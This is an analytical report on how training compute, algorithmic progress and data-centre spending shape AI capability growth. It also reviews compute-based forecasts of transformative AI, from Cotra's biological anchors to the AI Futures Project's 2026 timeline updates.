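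The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A common estimate of algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about 15x a year. The table shows how this changes if growth in physical compute falls to 2x a year.

| Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic progress, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to a hundredfold increase |
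|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 20 months |
| 2x | 3x | 6x | 31 months |
| 2x | 2x | 4x | 40 months |

The last row reflects the possibility that algorithmic progress may itself need compute. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them, so with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build this dependence into a forecasting model. The fall from 3x to 2x is only an illustration.

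### How closely capability follows compute

Mertens and colleagues tested how well training compute explains differences in language models' scores. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluded reasoning models, and compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their regression separates the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. A tenfold increase in compute goes with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

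Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores. For the best models, the paper's headline estimate is 80% to 90%. These are correlations, and developers with large training budgets also tend to have better data and more skilled engineers. The regression can only control for advantages that stay constant across a developer's models.

The result for the best models also depends on an uncertain estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, and conclude that compute can account for the entire improvement between the two models. Their figure presumably comes from LifeArchitect.ai, the website whose estimates they use for large proprietary models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the chip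 speed and 30% utilisation that Epoch assumes elsewhere, even the top of both ranges gives only a tenth of the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

On Epoch's ranges, GPT-4.5 used roughly 120 to 540 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Compute would then account for 1.6 to 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, which is still most of the improvement but leaves 0.3 to 0.9 points for better methods. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also explain why the model looks strangely inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression. Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and compute remained the largest contributor.

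A single exam stops being informative once most models pass it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting many exams on one scale, the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D here is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses no information about compute or dates, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

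That relationship is again a correlation, because later models use both more compute and better methods. To isolate compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family has four models of different sizes that share methods and data. On average, ten times more compute raised capability by 0.39 units. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

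Capability on this scale also correlates with the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Together, the two relationships imply that ten times more training compute, with unchanged methods, would make the time horizon about four times longer. Separate estimates for the three families range from three to five and a half times longer.

The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add 0.3 units a year at constant compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The evidence that compute helps is strong, but on that range, growing compute could account for anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the annual gain.

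### What algorithmic progress consists of

In a 2024 study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models, swapped out one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Together, all the components they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10.

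Gundlach and colleagues then trained two designs at a range of sizes, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it from 2017 onwards and underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352x. The change from Kaplan's mix of parameters and text to Chinchilla's, which also matters more at larger scales, adds a further factor of 3.7.

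Including the smaller changes, the total improvement is 3,360x. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from using more compute with a few inventions. A firm that adopted the transformer in 2017 but never enlarged its training runs would have missed most of the benefit.

These are controlled experiments rather than correlations, but the models were very small, with at most 30 million parameters. The 352x figure therefore rests on a long extrapolation, and a slightly different slope would change it greatly. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. The study leaves out everything invented after 2023 and covers improvements in data only through estimates from other papers.

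For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

Multiplying those gains gives 44x, but the newest recipe and newest data together achieved only about 15x over the oldest pair, or 1.57x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, with combined improvements worth 7.9x where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x. Estimates that multiply the gains from individual inventions are therefore probably too high. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made very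 large training runs possible.

| Estimate | Evidence | Algorithmic progress, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models, 2019–2025 methods | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published results of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores of 809 models | About 3.5x |
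| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, best models | 6x (range 1–50x) |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their total gain of 7.5x over about 20 months, converted to an annual rate. The gain was not steady, since all of it appears between the first and second of their three periods. Ho and colleagues' estimate ranges from 4x with LLaMA 2 to 20x with LLaMA 3.1, depending on which family of models they use to measure the effect of compute, and they are suspicious of the higher figure. Patel and Han quote Ho's team as estimating 3x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x.

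Several well-known estimates are around 3x or 4x, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that they measure different things. Amodei's guess of about 4x a year is for the compute needed to train a model, while a similar figure from *Price of Progress* is for the cost of running one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that changing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

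For frontier models, efficiency gains of 3x a year seem a reasonable working figure, but only while compute is growing quickly. That rate may not last. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with the older LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Rapid progress measured from an old starting point therefore does not guarantee further savings on today's methods.

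### Better models from smaller training runs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

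OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding, the company didn't have time for the additional experiments and training problems this would have required. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the methods matured, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

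Epoch found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Ho and colleagues find that capability growth accelerated over much the same period, with the best models improving by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The size of the final training run was therefore a poor guide to progress in those years. Total compute may have been a better guide. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and reasoning models also use more compute for each answer.

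Developers with much smaller budgets also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will take less than a year to reach open models (those anyone can download), including some small enough to run on a personal computer. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell 50-fold in about two years.

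Followers can spend less partly because others have already paid for the exploration. They can read published research, train on the output of leading models, or learn that a result is possible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The usual compute figure for a small model leaves out the compute behind any larger model that helped to train it. Rapid catch-up is therefore good evidence that an existing capability gets cheaper, but weaker evidence that a developer could have reached it first on a small budget.

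### Limits on data and reinforcement learning

More compute is less useful for pre-training if developers run out of good text. Patel and Han note that most of the text collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, so choosing more carefully uses up a finite stock. Stricter selection also leaves less text, and developers would have to train a large model on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

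Developers already extend the supply with synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but say they have no particular reason to think it will fail. Reinforcement learning instead needs problems that can be marked automatically and reliably, and people have to design many of these. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

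Reinforcement learning may also be an inefficient use of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimates its returns from charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting o1 compute for 100 times longer per problem raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing its reinforcement learning 100-fold raised the score only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

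Ord also compares inference and reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so it would take about a million times more compute.

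This inefficiency hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. A tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training bill if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 if the two start out equal. xAI's own chart suggests that they were already equal for its Grok 4 model by July 2025. Ord expected a further 10x or 100x increase in reinforcement learning to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Developers would then have to rely increasingly on longer computation per answer, which costs money every time a customer uses the model.

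This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Much of the conflict arises because Ord and Epoch count different effects. Reinforcement learning slightly improves a model's answers at a fixed length, and it also teaches the model to use much longer reasoning well. Ord separates the two effects and finds that the longer reasoning brought most of the benefit, while Epoch's comparison appears to include both. On either account, a developer that wants the full benefit needs more inference compute.

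Ord's estimate rests mostly on one company's charts and one mathematics competition, and he had to infer how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5. It also describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and more efficient reinforcement learning would change the exchange rate. In September 2026, Patel and Han still attributed many of the previous two years' gains to reinforcement learning. Their view is compatible with Ord's forecast of another jump or two, so it does not settle whether the returns are running out.

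### How AI firms divide their compute

The training run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. The table gives the best available estimates of spending, which come from press reports for OpenAI and Anthropic and from stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI compiled the spending figures for all four companies, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs.

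| Developer | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final training runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The last column covers slightly different months from the others. The rest of the R&D compute goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. The shares measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

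OpenAI has since shifted its compute towards serving customers. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its total capacity grew 4.5-fold during the year, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million. If its use of chips follows its spending, the compute available for R&D grew only about threefold. When customers take a rising share of a developer's compute, the total therefore grows faster than the compute used for research and training.

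The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Around 16 million were probably in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five used a little under 40%. Some of the remainder runs other companies' models, and some runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, which take up a large part of Meta's own chips.

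These shares give a rough idea of how much data-centre spending reaches final training runs. If the five developers use 40% of the world's AI compute, half of that goes to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D compute goes to final runs, final runs use about 2% of the total. The calculation applies OpenAI's proportions to all five developers, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even so, most of the roughly $800 billion that the five largest American spenders will invest in 2026 will pay for something other than training frontier models.

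The leading developers' compute can nevertheless grow faster than capex, because they can take a larger share of the world's chips and each generation of chips does more per dollar. In 2025, the capex of the largest cloud companies grew about 70%, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. The 2.2-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's argument about lead times is much lower because it measures OpenAI's spending rather than its compute.

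OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing power faster than the world's stock grows only until they use most of that stock. They had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

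## How compute growth enters forecasts of transformative AI

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI predicts when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to build it. The forecaster first estimates the compute needed to train such a system with today's methods. The forecaster then projects how much a developer will spend on a training run, how much computation each dollar will buy, and how quickly better methods will reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute, meaning the compute a developer can buy adjusted for better methods, reaches the initial estimate.

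Growth in training compute depends largely on rising spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year. Together these account for the 5x annual growth in training compute. Including algorithmic progress of 3x a year, effective compute grows about 15x a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI needs a million times more effective compute than the best current model. At today's growth rates, developers would reach that level in five years. If spending stopped growing but chips and methods kept improving at their current pace, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year and reaching that level would take just over nine years.

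Fast growth also makes errors in the estimated compute requirement matter less. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the forecast date is ten months later at today's growth rates, but a year and a half later if spending is flat.

### From the human brain to coding tests

Early forecasters compared computers with the brain. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, outlines the history of this method alongside its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

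In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than just run one. She added an estimate of algorithmic progress and reached a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Spending matters in her method because it pays for the training run.

Spending matters in more ways in Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, because it pays for training runs, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate a fifth. Research speeds up as AI takes over tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with updated figures the model gives the late 2020s or early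 2030s.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model available on Epoch AI's website, simulates investment, output and automation together, so spending is partly a result of the model. It also includes the extra cost of expanding quickly. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

The AI Futures Project now bases the compute requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. Its forecasters extrapolate these horizons, judge how long a task an AI must manage before it could do all of a company's coding, and estimate the effective compute this would take. In their simulations, compute and staff produce better methods, which bring that level closer. Software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI in most of the simulations, so spending on larger training runs matters less than in Cotra's method, though researchers still need compute for their experiments.

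In December 2025 the group compared this model with the one behind AI 2027. With Eli Lifland's settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about one year of the delay to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to counting experimental compute as an input to research, two to a smaller effect from AI automating research, and one to other changes in the settings.

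The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 assumed that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25x and the company's share of it growing 1.5x. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says that the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work forecasts slower growth, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. One of the model's authors also explains in a comment that the AI Futures Project assumes slower growth in compute and staff the further ahead it projects.

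In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, estimated coding uplift at 2x. He thought that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months and that coding would be fully automated at about 20x. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

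This calculation does not include a figure for data-centre spending, but compute contributed to the five-month doubling time. In the full model, slower growth in compute lengthens that doubling time.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over that period, so anyone who extends the trend is assuming that compute will keep growing as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if it doesn't. They begin with:

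Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for better methods, so AC is effective compute. F is whatever relationship connects effective compute to the time horizon. A separate equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here t is time and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ reflects how much research benefits from more experiments, and β reflects how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. Both are positive. The equation does not include researchers, human or artificial.

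Dividing by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute (E) raises this rate, while better methods (A) lower it. The rate settles when methods grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at the current rate of compute growth, most of this adjustment takes months rather than years.

If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's R&D compute, the two equations combine to give:

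growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which doubles its doubling time.

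Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take their estimate of λ/β, 0.95, from separate research on OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer if methods stay the same. This is slightly below the range of 3 to 5.5 times in Ho and colleagues' study of Meta's models. If experimental compute also rises tenfold and methods have time to catch up, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times longer.

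### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of the time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same across model families. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran some Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

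Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level. A single shared slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. To adjust for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have produced each model's loss, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

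This is good evidence that compute lengthens the time horizon when methods stay the same, although it comes from only two families. It doesn't test whether better methods depend on experimental compute, and much of the predicted slowdown comes from assuming that they do. If methods kept improving at their usual rate, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

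Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. They assume that staff numbers keep rising as compute growth slows, but the same investors usually pay for both.

### What a compute slowdown does to the dates

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that, with this slowdown, models will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

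Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. The delays are also longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A curve that flattens fits the data slightly better than a straight line, and it implies a delay of seven years for one-week tasks instead of two.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would need about 3.4 doublings to reach a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times longer. The table shows how long this takes at the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and at the recent doubling time of about four months. The last row uses Vladimir Nesov's estimate, explained below, that compute would grow 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x if spending stopped rising.

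| Growth of compute | Seven-month doubling time | Four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate continues | 24 months | 14 months |
| Half the past rate | 47 months | 27 months |
| Spending stops rising | 89 months | 51 months |

These figures assume that the slowdown starts immediately. If compute instead grows at its past rate until January 2028 and at half that rate afterwards, the delay is shorter. Starting from 16 hours in November 2026, the four-month trend reaches one month at about the time the slowdown begins, so there is no delay. The seven-month trend reaches one month in September 2029, about ten months later than it would without a slowdown.

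### Problems with the model

Whitfill and colleagues leave AI labour out of their equation for improvements in methods, so their model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this and expect their forecast to hold only until such an explosion begins. If AI researchers can get much more out of each experiment, or find improvements that need little compute, a slowdown in data-centre construction will delay AI progress less than the model predicts.

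The recent acceleration is also hard to fit into the model. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, so the time horizon is growing 1.75 times as fast. Unless growth in R&D compute has sped up by a similar factor, something else must have changed. The acceleration also appears on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo attributed the acceleration to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024. Like Ord, he expected that expansion to become harder to sustain, which would return progress to its long-run rate. This expectation is reasonable, but Epoch AI's index was still rising in a straight line in November 2026. If progress does return to its long-run rate, the seven-month column of the table is the better guide.

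OpenAI's plans have also grown since September 2025. The company now forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will grow 2.5x a year, compared with 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. If growth in R&D compute slowed by the same proportion, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to just over eight months under the model.

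That estimate could be too low or too high. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so compute will grow faster than power. But customers may take a larger share of that compute, and the November elections may lead OpenAI to lower its forecast. The forecast also stops before 2028, when the slowdown in the older plan begins.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), argues that training compute cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond this decade unless AI becomes a huge commercial success. He bases this on the price of the computer systems that train frontier models.

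| Year | Training system | Cost | Compute for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | – | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 (projected) | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 (projected) | – | $770 billion | – |

The computing speed of AI training systems rises about 3.55x a year, mostly because each one costs much more than the last. Nesov thinks a $140 billion system is just about plausible in 2028, but he thinks nobody will pay $770 billion in 2030 for AI that has not yet proved its worth. Once spending stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which he puts at 1.4x a year. Training systems will have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold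 increase would take until about 2050.

The 2028 system looks affordable because it would cost less than a fifth of what the five largest American spenders are investing in 2026. The 2030 system would cost almost as much as their entire 2026 investment, and the same firms also have to pay for the chips that serve customers.

Whether anyone could afford the 2030 system therefore depends on revenue. The AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion in December 2025 and growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach about $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2028, and Nesov's limit would not apply. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $640 billion by the end of 2030, less than the 2030 system would cost.

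Nesov also doubts that the extra compute would be as useful after 2028. A model trained on the $140 billion system might ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens of text. Developers could perhaps collect 100 trillion and repeat them 14 times, with poor results. Reinforcement learning might not fill the gap, because it may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has. He cites experiments in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the test). He expects developers to find out by 2028 whether more reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

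Several replies to his essay suggest a milder slowdown. Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink if demand stopped growing, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov answers that even eliminating these margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter expects the supply of chips to grow 1.3x a year and each chip to improve 1.2x, so total compute would grow 1.56x a year and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. If compute instead grew 1.49x a year, Epoch AI's newer estimate of how fast chips improve, it would take 19.

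Nesov's argument is strongest as an account of how spending has affected compute growth so far. Epoch AI likewise finds that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. But 2050 is when compute would have grown another 2,000-fold, and transformative AI might need much less than that. His argument also covers only physical compute, so better methods could bring transformative AI sooner.

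### Current forecasts and their definitions

Most recent forecasts are for an AI ability that would come before transformative AI, though they define that ability differently. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is more capable still, so a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither definition requires the wider economy to have changed.

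In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's latest dates. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives this a slightly lower chance. The table includes older forecasts for comparison.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to arrive | Forecast |
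|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | By December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
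| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | Median of 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey. The questions about tasks and occupations sound almost equivalent, yet their median answers are 69 years apart, so the academics' answers depended heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project also suspects that most of these experts had not thought much about the question. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular date. It also predates most reasoning models.

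The newest dates for transformative AI come from a small group of people who read the same evidence and each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises of their arguments are still hotly contested.

### Why forecasters moved their dates

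New information about data-centre spending explains little of the change in forecasts in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new results from AI models, including a doubling time of about four months for the length of METR tasks they can complete. As of August, the group had not updated the compute projections in its model since December, although Brendan Halstead, a co-author, said he had become more optimistic about AI capex in the meantime.

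The largest change came in November, after METR reported on how AI was affecting research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused some 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their biggest single source of evidence.

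Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 2050 in her 2020 report. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the new evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Six years of rising spending helped fund the systems behind this evidence, so compute still contributed to the change of view, although the forecasters were responding to what the systems could do.

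Outsiders cannot easily check that evidence, because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report on the grounds that it would help competitors. METR said a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. At the low end, Anthropic would be only slightly ahead of its historical pace, which would hardly justify moving a forecast by three years.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using time horizons at all. He cites figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, where the systems complete much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's tests would suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted or METR's trend implied. METR's tasks need clear rules for success, which ordinary work often lacks. If Naam is right, models could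 reach a one-month horizon on METR's tests and still fail at most month-long projects.

Past forecasts, however, mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

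Todd's findings are a good reason not to dismiss forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon as hype. They are weaker evidence about dates that depend on AI transforming research, which is a bigger step than steady improvement on tests. Naam's figures bear more directly on that step, but they come from two companies and cover only a few months of change. The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 seem possible but overconfident, because they rely heavily on one report whose main evidence is missing.

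### What a crash in spending would change

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends can continue until 2030, but names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

A crash would not immediately reduce the world's compute, because installed chips would keep working. If, after the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, buyers had kept purchasing at that year's level, the stock would have grown 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. If purchases had halved, it would still have grown by a third in the first year. These figures ignore chips that wear out. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, holding purchases flat would slow the time horizon's growth by a little over half in the first year and by more than two-thirds in the second.

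Algorithmic progress may respond only gradually to a slowdown in compute growth. One commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two to three years to fall to half its present rate, because researchers would have ideas left over from the period of rapid growth and would learn to use their existing chips better. Whitfill and colleagues assume a much quicker adjustment, though they acknowledge that training new models takes time. The difference matters a great deal for milestones forecast before 2030.

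The largest AI developers might also do better or worse than the industry as a whole. They could rent more chips at lower prices from cloud companies that had lost customers. But a developer that relies on investors to cover its losses might not be able to afford even those prices.

The AI Futures Project's dates do not take all of this into account. Since August, its forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The project introduced that condition mainly to exclude government intervention, and does not explain how it applies if investors stop paying.

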